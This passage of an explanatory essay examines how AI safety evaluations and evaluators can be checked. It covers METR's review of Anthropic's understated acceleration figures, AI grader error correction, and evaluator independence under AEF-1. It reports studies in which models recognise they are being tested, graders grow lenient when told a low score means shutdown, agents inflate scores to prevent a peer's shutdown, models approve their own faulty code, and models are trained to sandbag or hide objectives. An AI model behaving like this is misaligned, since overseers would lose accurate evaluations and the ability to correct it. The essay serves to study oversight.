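METR's later estimate does not show that the August statement was false, because the two figures cover different months and measure different quantities. Anthropic estimated how much AI sped up its research, while METR estimated the acceleration from all causes. If progress doubled and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. The charge of understatement is based on METR's comparison of the public report with the private version and other internal data.

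The wording also affected a safety threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report and of Anthropic's policy, went further and said a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed.

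None of this proves that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. A company might choose the lower description because it is wary of announcing a milestone on uncertain evidence, wants to hide its progress from competitors, or would face new obligations if it crossed a threshold. But Anthropic's planned share sale gave it a reason to advertise rapid progress. The evidence for the understatement is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular motive.

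### The evidence that readers cannot see

Readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust too. METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that was not already public. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could tell readers when a redaction affected an important finding. METR wrote that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk.

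Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions more fully than most press reports showed. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, he argued that a roadmap for faster AI development would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called the decision a trade-off that Anthropic was still reviewing, and promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stands in relation to its safety policy.

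His argument is strong for details of method but weaker for summary figures. If a training technique had doubled Anthropic's pace, publishing it could help every other developer do the same. But writing "roughly two" instead of "not yet by a factor of 2" in August would have told competitors very little about how to go faster.

Some redactions also hide how METR reached its conclusions. thezvi thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. METR admitted that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

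The redactions were unusually heavy for METR. Earlier in the year, METR reported on the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where marked in the text. The November investigation went deeper into one company's commercial secrets, so heavier redaction is not surprising. But access that makes an evaluator better informed can also make its report harder to check.

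### A staff survey in place of a test

Anthropic's reports from earlier in the year contain the weaker kind of evidence, a conclusion that goes beyond its support. In February 2026, the company released Claude Opus 4.6 with a system card, its published account of the model's tests. Anthropic had to decide whether the model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, because its policy required stronger protections for a model with that ability. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of the automated tests, so those tests could no longer rule the ability out.

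Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. In the final count, none believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Some had first given answers that suggested it could. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

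Asking people to clarify their answers is reasonable when a question is confusing. But if a company checks only the answers that would trigger stronger protections, the number of those answers can only fall. Suppose "yes" is the answer that would trigger them, and two people say yes by mistake while two others say no by mistake. Checking only the yes answers corrects the first two mistakes and leaves the other two, so the corrected survey is more reassuring than a fully accurate one would be.

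The sample of 16 is also small. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random and nobody had changed an answer, a result of zero would be consistent with up to about 17% of staff disagreeing (at 95% confidence). The respondents worked for the company whose launch depended on the answer. They knew the model far better than most outsiders, so it made sense to ask them, but not to rely mainly on their opinion.

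Staff opinion also featured in the risk report that Anthropic published that month, which METR later said did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that a survey of how staff used the model had too few respondents, insufficiently detailed questions, and poor framing. METR concluded that the survey was little evidence about the overall level of risk.

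METR added that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. That error would cause a survey to exaggerate how much AI helps, so unreliable surveys do not always make the results more reassuring.

METR's deeper objection was that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could do the work by itself. METR reported finding roughly this in November. A survey about replacing junior researchers could miss the main change, because a model that can't replace them can still help senior researchers work much faster.

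The results were more ambiguous for the next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that one of 18 researchers surveyed thought it was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level colleague. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying conversation would lower the count, as it had the previous time, but this time it published the answers without one. That made the survey more informative, because readers could see the disagreement.

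### An evaluator that gave no verdict

Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception and scheming, also tested Claude Opus 4.6. It received early versions in late January, less than two weeks before launch. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the output often included remarks that the model was probably being tested.

A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. Apollo judged that it could not learn much about the model's alignment (whether its goals and conduct match what its developers intend) without substantial new experiments. These would have taken considerable time, so Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment. The system card included this decision and a warning not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

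Apollo could truthfully have written that it found no flagrant misbehaviour, and many readers would have taken that as a pass. By declining, Apollo gave up the chance to publish a finding in a prominent launch document, but it kept a weak result from looking strong. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the refusal.

The refusal did not delay the launch. Anthropic had done its own alignment tests and did not treat Apollo's verdict as a condition of release. Unless the developer or a regulator has agreed to wait for an evaluator's certification, a refusal only lets readers know that they have one less piece of evidence.

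### Less time to find a fault

Apollo's experience suggests how short deadlines can affect results. SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra were an extreme case, but complaints about testing time are older. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

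OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. This is plausible for tests with a fixed set of questions, since a computer can run thousands of them overnight. It is less convincing for tests in which an expert looks for unexpected weaknesses, because each attempt depends on what the expert learned from the last one.

A developer can influence the conclusion of an honest safety report by setting the launch date. Suppose a model has a serious fault that a team has a 5% chance of finding each day. The team has about a 23% chance of finding it within five days, 64% within 20 days and 95% within 60. If it has only five days, it will probably report that it found nothing.

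Short testing periods are grounds for suspicion, but they don't prove that results were distorted. Developers face competition and have real reasons to move quickly, and a shorter test may miss little if a new model closely resembles the last one. Someone would have to repeat the test with more time and find a serious fault that the first team missed to show that the short test distorted the result.

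### Thresholds that change as models approach them

Companies also sometimes revise a threshold, or the duties attached to it, at about the time their models approach it. In May 2025, roughly a week before announcing the release of Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security requirements for that level. The requirements no longer covered theft by some employees who already had access to systems that handle the model.

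Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, called the company's justification for this "last minute change" dubious. He also argued that its security commitments were far too weak for the risks of automated AI research. As he read the policy, it would not require the next level of security until AI was speeding up research about fivefold. He added that other companies had made worse commitments.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. In earlier versions, the company had pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under the new version, it would not necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe.

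OpenAI had made a related change in April 2025. Its revised framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly announce any adjustment.

These arguments about competition have some merit, because a pause by one company may not reduce the total risk if others carry on. But they also serve the interests of the company making them, and every developer can use them to justify weaker safeguards. If each company relaxes its rules because of the others, all of them may end up less careful than any would have chosen to be on its own.

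The timing of a revision doesn't show whether its motive was self-serving. A badly drawn threshold may cause no trouble while models are far below it, so a company acting in good faith will also tend to discover the fault when a model gets close. Corrections that nearly always weakened a company's rules would be stronger evidence of self-interest. The record here is mixed. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, but in the same revision it committed to publishing regular risk reports, which gave METR something specific to criticise.

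### When companies publish bad news

Some decisions went against the company's immediate commercial interest. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did poorly in internal alignment tests. According to press reports, the model did not reliably keep to what it had permission to do. OpenAI accepted the unfavourable result even though it owned the tests, set the standard and stood to gain from the launch.

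OpenAI may also have been protecting itself. AI agents had caused several widely reported hacking incidents earlier in the year, and another one soon after a launch could have harmed the company more than the delay did. If so, concern for its reputation encouraged caution, but that concern is weaker for dangers that take longer to become visible.

Anthropic's August report, which METR found to understate acceleration, also contained bad news about the company. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its use of classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests, and raised an earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons as a result.

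thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, who had at first been sceptical of these reports, gave the company credit for revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. But he made his approval conditional on Anthropic not having silently left out the worst. A company that volunteers nine faults may be hiding a tenth, and admitting the nine makes readers less likely to look for it. On the other hand, a company that only wanted to appear safe would have had little reason to reveal a failure that no outsider had noticed.

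METR's other reviews of Anthropic also count against a general pattern of distortion. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, and found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, the review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

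METR's two most critical findings, in May and November, both concerned automated research. The best tests of it had stopped being informative, so Anthropic had to rely more on surveys and judgement, and the details were among its most valuable secrets. Distortion is probably most likely under those conditions, because the company is freest to choose its wording and outsiders are least able to check it. Four reviews of one company are too few to be sure of this, and that company let an evaluator compare its public and private reports. A developer that never allowed such a comparison could have understated much more without anyone finding out.

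## How can the graders themselves be graded?

METR caught Anthropic's understatement by comparing the public report with the private figures. Researchers can measure how often a grader is wrong in a similar way, by comparing its verdicts with verdicts already known to be correct. This works for evaluation organisations and for AI graders, which are language models that score another model's output. AI graders are easier to check because researchers can run them thousands of times at little cost.

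### Correcting an AI grader's score

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and an AI grader passes or fails each answer. Let a be the share of good answers that the grader passes, and b the share of bad answers that it passes. A perfect grader would have a = 1 and b = 0.

The reported pass rate has two parts. If t is the true share of good answers, the good answers contribute t × a and the bad ones contribute (1 − t) × b:

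observed = t × a + (1 − t) × b

Solving for t gives the correction:

true pass rate = (observed − b) / (a − b)

If a grader passes 95% of good answers (a = 0.95) and 30% of bad ones (b = 0.30), and 60% of the answers are good, the good answers add 57 percentage points to the score and the bad ones add 12, so the reported score is 69%. The formula recovers the true rate of (0.69 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.39 / 0.65 = 60%.

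Epidemiologists have long used this formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI graders and point out that grading errors can make a model's score too high or too low. The grader in the example wrongly fails 5% of good answers, so it scores a model that is nearly always right slightly too low. Its two kinds of error cancel out when about 86% of the model's answers are good, and below that rate it reports too high a score.

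| True pass rate | Reported if a = 0.95 and b = 0.30 | Reported if a = 0.60 and b = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 52% |
| 60% | 69% | 56% |
| 95% | 92% | 60% |

The first grader shrinks a true gap of 75 points between the weakest and strongest models to 49 points, and the second shrinks it to less than eight. The correction divides by a − b, which restores the gap but also magnifies every error by the same factor. Overestimating the second grader's b as 0.52 instead of 0.50 lowers the corrected rate for the middle model from 60% to 50%. The same 0.02 error with the first grader lowers it only to 59%. When a and b are equal, the grader passes good and bad answers equally often, so its scores contain no information about the true rate and the formula divides by zero.

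### What the human sample can and cannot fix

People supply both numbers by grading a sample of answers that the AI has also graded. Suppose they find 100 good answers and 100 bad ones, and the first grader passed 95 of the good and 30 of the bad. The margin of error must allow for chance in the test questions and in both halves of the human sample. With 1,000 test questions, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a corrected rate of 60%, plus or minus about 8 points at 95% confidence. An ordinary interval, which allows only for chance in the test questions, would run from 66% to 72% and miss the true rate. For the second grader, the same amount of human grading gives an interval from 0% to 100%.

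Grading more answers with AI barely helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human sample. A million test questions would narrow the first grader's margin only from 8 points to 7. The people could have had a margin of about 7 points without any AI grader by grading 200 randomly chosen answers themselves. Lee and colleagues estimated a and b for seven AI graders on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to beat human grading alone, though one of them was on an easier benchmark. Their formula implies that a grader that is equally accurate on good and bad answers has to be right about 85% of the time before it improves precision.

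AI grading therefore saves the most work when one human-graded sample can be used for many models. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still holds if a new model gives more or fewer good answers than the old one, provided that a and b stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a and b can differ between models. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. With Mistral Large as the grader, a − b was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. A correction that used the same a and b for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points that made the wrong result look conclusive.

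Using separate values for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Prediction-powered inference did better. It starts from the human grades for each model and uses the AI grades only to refine them, so a poor AI grader does less harm. It correctly put Gemma ahead, though by about 15 points, three times the real gap. Fiedler recommends reporting a − b for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when the figure is low or differs between models. This does not guarantee a correct comparison, because on mathematics questions the shared correction turned a near-tie into an apparent gap of 9 points even though a − b did not clearly differ between the two models.

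The sample that humans grade also has to contain the kind of answers the AI grader will be used on. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal problems, tests whether an AI grader can stand in for a human reviewer. GPT-5.4-mini passed when the solutions came from people and failed when they came from AI models. The result is tentative because there were only five reviewers, but it is a reason not to check a grader on student essays and then use it on chatbot answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from ten governments' institutes and offices, tells evaluators to compare AI grades with human ones on a representative sample.

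### How lenient are AI graders?

Much of the published evidence shows a high b. *OSReward* (2026) tested AI graders that decide whether an agent has finished a task on a computer. Wrongful passes outnumbered wrongful fails by three to one across all the graders, and by about two to one among the strongest. In two-thirds of all errors, the grader accepted an unfinished task.

*QEDBENCH* (2026) compares AI and human grades for university-level math proofs and reports false-pass rates of 74.8% for Llama 4 Maverick and 38.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro, its strongest grader. It also cites an earlier study in which AI graders accepted more than 96% of correct solutions but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones. If a grader accepted 96% of correct solutions and 75% of invalid ones, a model that is right 20% of the time would score 79% and one that is right 80% of the time would score 92%, so both would look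 good to readers.

Not all AI graders are lenient, however. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), people and an AI grader marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The people accepted 72% of the answers and the AI only 62%, partly because it failed correct answers that lacked detail. From the paper's figures, a is 0.85 and b is 0.03, so this grader is strict but good. In *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026), most of the AI models that graded student work were harsher than the teaching assistants. Even in *QEDBENCH*, AI graders were too generous in combinatorics and too severe in complex analysis, so users can't apply a correction from one subject to another.

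A grader's leniency can also depend on what it is told about the consequences of its scores. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three AI graders each judge 1,520 answers, ranging from safe to overtly harmful, under four sets of instructions. One set did not mention consequences. The other three each added a single sentence, saying either that low scores would lead to retraining of the model being graded, that low scores would shut it down permanently, or that high scores would release it to millions of users.

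Telling graders the consequences of their scores had the largest effect on subtly harmful answers. One grader called 33.1% of them unsafe under neutral instructions, but only 23.3% when told that a high score would lead to release. Leniency tended to raise the pass rates for both safe answers (a) and harmful ones (b). Another grader, told that a low score meant retraining, passed 92.7% of safe answers, up from 90.0%, and 67.3% of subtly harmful ones, up from 61.3%.

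The nearly 10-point figure is the largest of 72 comparisons, so luck has probably inflated it, as it inflates the best of many benchmark scores. Gupta and colleagues found no increase in strictness in 58 of the 72, and calculated that chance would produce this less than one time in 1,000. But they counted no change as leniency, and the comparisons are not independent, because the same graders judged the same answers each time. The evidence that leniency increased is stronger than the evidence for how much it increased.

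They attribute the leniency to a trained tendency to avoid conflict. But all three sentences gave the graded model something to gain from a pass, so the graders could also have been favouring that model. One of the three graders writes out its reasoning, and a search of 4,560 of these records for words about retraining, shutdown or release found none. A keyword search can miss a paraphrase, but someone relying on the written reasoning would probably not have noticed the bias. Leaving the consequences out of the grader's instructions is easier than trying to detect their effect afterwards.

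### Do models prefer their own work?

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measures models' bias toward their own medical answers by comparing each model's ranking of its own answer with other models' rankings of the same answer. Counting how often a model prefers its own answer would not measure bias, because the best model in a group should prefer its own answer often. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the others did, including models whose answers rarely came first. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

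Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They suspected that writing style was confusing the measurements, so they had ten models judge lists of story requirements that models had picked from a common pool. Without labels, the models slightly favored other models' lists over their own. With labels, they gave higher scores to lists marked as their own and lower scores to lists marked as another model's, regardless of who had made them.

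The two findings are compatible if graders respond to familiar writing, or to content that matches their own idea of a good answer. Removing the name from a medical answer leaves both in place, while a list picked from a common pool has no writing style. In that case, blind grading will remove only the part of the bias that comes from labels.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) examines a case that matters more in practice, in which an AI agent checks its own actions. Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated code and other actions either in a fresh conversation or in the conversation where they had just produced them. Given one working piece of code and one broken one, a model in a fresh conversation rated the working one higher 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when it rated its own code later in the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated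 the code in a single response. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files.

Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, which seems to conflict with what Chae and colleagues found about labels. The difference may be due to the tasks, since a label has more room to influence the score when there is no correct answer, as with a list of story requirements, than when code either works or doesn't. Khullar and colleagues also found that the bias was much weaker, or absent, when models rated actions by other models or by people. Developers often test a monitoring model on a fixed set of such examples, which makes it look more reliable than it is when it monitors itself.

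Developers also use one model to grade others from the same company. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that the raw figures can confuse bias with real differences in quality. Studies that adjust for this have found small or inconsistent effects:

- In 7,489 judgments about child safety, *CAREBench* (2026) found that models were modestly more lenient towards their own family, but this did not substantially change how the tested models compared.
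- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that two graders favoured their own families, by 3.8% and 2.6%, while a third marked its own family down by 2.8%.
- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted the opinions of human raters and of outside models, and found no significant family preference in any of three families.

A grader from a different company is still a sensible precaution, but it is not an independent check, because two graders can agree by making the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

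An index that Anthropic published in September 2026 also raises the question of self-grading because, as the company noted, its own models made the ratings. In the index, the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. A constant bias toward Claude cannot explain that rise, because a rater that wrongly credited Claude with 5% of the work that people led would have produced a February figure of at least 5%. Part of the rise could have occurred because the rater became more generous between the two months or because the work became harder to attribute. The best check would be for people outside the company to rate a sample of the work from both months.

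### Raising a score to protect another model

In 2026 Potter and colleagues published a study of what they call peer-preservation, in which one AI agent resists the shutdown of another. In one test, an agent had to score 20 pieces of another agent's work. The work was deliberately poor enough to fail, and a failing score meant the second agent would go out of service. The first agent could read a record of their past collaboration, which described the other as a good, neutral or bad partner. Some models inflated the scores, and they did so more often when the record described a good partner.

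*Peer Preservation in LLMs a Replication and Deep Dive* describes a second team's attempt to repeat the study's main findings with five of the original eight models and 50 runs per condition. The direction of the effect replicated in most scenarios, but its size did not. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while some rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20.

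The second team also replaced the AI partner with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI, which counts against models being especially loyal to other AIs. Their behavior looks more like the reluctance to disappoint a colleague that Moore et al. describe in human auditors.

Neither team established why the models did this. Both used an AI grader, GPT-4.1-mini, to extract the scores from the transcripts, although the second team checked 50 of the extracted scores by hand. The scenarios also stated the relationship and the stakes, which most grading instructions don't, so the results are better evidence that a grader can behave this way than of how often it does in ordinary testing. As with Gupta and colleagues' experiment, a developer can reduce the risk by not telling the grader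 whose work it is marking or what depends on the score.

### Testing evaluators with planted faults

An evaluation organisation also has an a and a b: a is the share of sound systems it passes, and b is the share of faulty ones. We can rarely measure these from real cases, because nobody knows for certain which systems are faulty. An organiser can solve this problem by planting faults in the systems.

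In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and had no access to its inner workings or training data, failed. In a later exercise by the UK's AISI, one team trained some models to underperform deliberately on tests, and a second team could not reliably tell them apart from ordinary models.

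The ordinary models in the AISI exercise made it possible to detect alarmist bias. An evaluator that raised the alarm about every system would find every planted fault, so its bias would go unnoticed if all the models were faulty.

Finding every planted fault in a small test doesn't show that an evaluator rarely misses faults. An evaluator that misses 10% of faults would still have about a 4% chance of finding all 30 in a test (0.9³⁰), so after a perfect score, the true miss rate could still be almost 10% at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the evaluator would have to find about 300 faults without missing any. This would be expensive, since each fault may require training a separate model. Anthropic's exercise had four teams and one model, which is enough to show that skilled people can find such an objective but not to estimate how often they would.

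The result also applies only to faults like the planted ones. Suppose the evaluator misses 5% of faults that resemble those in the exercise and 60% of faults of a kind that nobody thought to plant. If real faults are split evenly between the two, its overall miss rate is 32.5%, even if it was certified at 5%.

People also search harder when they know there is something to find. Airport security services therefore insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, so screeners never know which bag is a test. An AI developer could similarly give its outside evaluators a model with planted faults during a routine assessment and tell them afterwards. Someone other than the developer would have to oversee this, because a developer that wanted a lenient evaluator could plant only easy faults.

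### Comparing evaluators with one another

Chemical and medical laboratories check each other through proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories and each measures them separately. The organiser then scores each result by dividing its distance from a reference value by the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a score above two is a warning and a score above three requires a correction.

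An organiser could grade AI evaluators by giving each one the same frozen model and the same test of its safeguards. If the reference refusal rate is 80% and the acceptable spread is 4 points, an evaluator that reports 91% is off by 2.75 times that spread and should look for a mistake in its method. But the organiser needs a trustworthy reference. If it uses the average of all the participants, a mistake that most of them share will distort the reference, and any evaluator that avoided it will appear wrong.

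The larger obstacle is that AI evaluators often measure different things. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, the founder of Humane Intelligence, who says she always has to work out with the client what counts as good. Shea Brown, the founder of the audit firm BABL AI, says that numbers are hard to compare when every firm invents its own test, and that clients cannot tell which firms are competent. Both founders' businesses would benefit from clearer standards, but their complaint also reflects badly on their own field. Evaluators would need to agree on some common tests before anyone could compare their results, and formal accreditation would face the same difficulty.

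Government institutes have started to check graders through joint tests. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in which they all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Their network published its first guidance in 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance explains why honest testers can get different scores from the same model. Companies hosting the model may run it at lower numerical precision or limit how much text it can take in, and its answers can vary even at settings meant to remove randomness. The network therefore wants every tester to use the same scoring rules and record the exact configuration. But the guidance mainly covers automated tests of ability. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards and the special problems of testing agents, both important parts of a safety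 assessment.

The attempt to repeat the peer-preservation study ran into the same problem. The second team reached the models through a different service, which could have changed the results. But when Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash in their own unchanged set-up, they did not reproduce their published figures either. The second team suspects that Google had changed something behind the service, but nobody outside the company could confirm this.

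When both teams can examine the same version, a second search can also help estimate how many faults remain. Suppose one team finds 20 faults and another, working separately, finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably finds about half of all faults, which suggests a total of 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. This calculation needs no planted faults, but it assumes that the teams search independently and that all faults are equally hard to find. If both teams use the same tools, they will tend to find the same easy faults. If 14 faults were on both lists instead of 10, the estimated total would fall to about 21, and the teams would conclude that they had found everything.

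## What must an AI auditor do to count as independent?

An evaluator can find every planted fault in an exercise and still be lenient with a developer whose business it hopes to keep. In Gujarat, the same audit firms passed fewer readings at plants assigned to them at random than at plants that had hired them. Established professions therefore regulate an auditor's ties to the client as well as its competence. AI evaluators have begun to write such rules for themselves, and the European Union is working out how to score evaluators on their independence.

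### Ways to control a conflict of interest

An evaluator who owns shares in a developer could face several kinds of rule before testing its newest model. A ban would make her sell the shares or turn down the job. A disclosure rule would let her run the test if the report mentioned the shares. A recusal rule would let her organisation keep the job but give her part of it to a colleague. Cooling-off periods cover past and future ties. They might keep a former employee of the developer off the test for two years, or stop the evaluator from taking a job there until a year after it. Publication rules instead limit the developer, by setting whether it can cut, delay or block the report.

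Bans give readers the most certainty, but they shrink a field that has only a few hundred full-time specialists, some of whom learned their skills at the companies they now examine. Recusal is hard on small teams. METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff, so recusing one full-time person would have removed 40% of the team.

Disclosure is easy, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was higher. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Professional readers of a safety report may be more careful, but if they learn that an evaluator used to work for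 the developer, they still don't know how much to adjust the conclusion, or even in which direction.

A cooling-off period weakens the temptation of a future job at the developer but doesn't remove it. If the job would pay an evaluator $600,000 a year more than she earns now, four years there are worth an extra $2.4 million. If she has to wait out the first of those years, she still gains $1.8 million. The wait probably does more good by making an informal promise of a job unreliable, since the company may no longer want to hire her a year later.

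### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published its AEF-1 standard on 4 December 2025. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members, including METR, SecureBio, Transluce and the research organisation RAND. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that METR staff contributed to the standard. Evaluators therefore wrote the rules they would have to follow, much as American accountants did until Enron collapsed.

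The standard applies to one evaluation at a time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets out its main conditions. The evaluator must at least be able to ask the model any question, and ideally should also see the model's internal workings. It needs enough computing power to revise its tests as it learns, and enough time to be thorough. It must also be free to decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.

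Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". This requirement is narrow, because a developer could supply 40% of an evaluator's income, which the evaluator could hardly afford to lose, without having any say in how the evaluator was run. Section 2.4 covers weaker ties. It requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest, and includes specific questions about shareholdings and about staff who also work for the developer or its direct competitors. For evaluators who work inside AI companies, AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) also rules out pay that depends on the findings.

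AEF-1 comes with a checklist, which the evaluator fills in and publishes with its report. The entries describe what happened in that evaluation, so they are more useful than a general promise of independence. For example, a reader can look up whether anyone on the team also worked for the developer. But the evaluator is vouching for itself, so in ISO/IEC 17000 terms a completed checklist is a declaration rather than a certificate. Its value depends on whether an outsider could catch a false answer.

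METR has published the checklist with at least two major reports in 2026, its May study of AI agents inside four companies and its November assessment of Anthropic. METR wrote that the May study involved "more editorial independence than in previous external evaluation engagements". *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* reports that the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1.

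### What published reports left out

*Audit Cards*, a paper from earlier in 2025, shows why evaluators needed a common format. Staufer, Yang and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed people in the field and examined existing evaluation reports. Most of the reports omitted the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, or level and type of access to the model. Most of the regulations and frameworks the researchers examined also gave little guidance on how to report an evaluation rigorously.

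An audit card is a short summary proposed to accompany every evaluation. It has six headings: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what resources and access they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the result. The card would overlap a good deal with an AEF-1 checklist, but it sets no minimum standard. A card could be complete and accurate even if the evaluation was worthless, for example if two friends of the chief executive tested the model for an afternoon and the company approved the text.

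### What the checklist misses

The most detailed criticism of AEF-1 comes from the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman. His first post on the subject, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), was about the Forum's members, of which there are now twelve. He found the same names recurring on their boards and in their histories. One METR board member, for example, had been a founding adviser at Transluce. The chief executive of another member organisation used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. He also argued that many of the members, with a few exceptions, grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has made the dangers of AI one of its priorities.

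People involved in the project then contacted Bak-Coleman and pointed him to AEF-1, which did not reassure him. In his second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) complains that the standard has about 19 pages and 39 references, roughly a third of them to its writers' own work, but does not draw on the large body of research about conflicts of interest. By comparison, the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) takes about a page.

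His clearest example is employment. The checklist question covers people who work for the developer, or a direct competitor, while evaluating it. Someone who left the developer last month, has just finished a consulting contract there or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats an interest as relevant if it arose in the 48 months before an author submitted the paper. The ICMJE's disclosure form covers the previous 36 months.

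Bak-Coleman gives three cases:

- During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, and the checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment.
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI, and whom OpenAI credits as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.
- A former OpenAI employee joined METR and worked on its May report, which covered OpenAI. The checklist in that report does not show his earlier job.

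A 48-month look-back would have caught the second and third cases but not the first, because that one involved an offer of future employment. None of the three cases shows that a tie changed a finding. METR's assessment of Anthropic was less favorable than the company's own public account.

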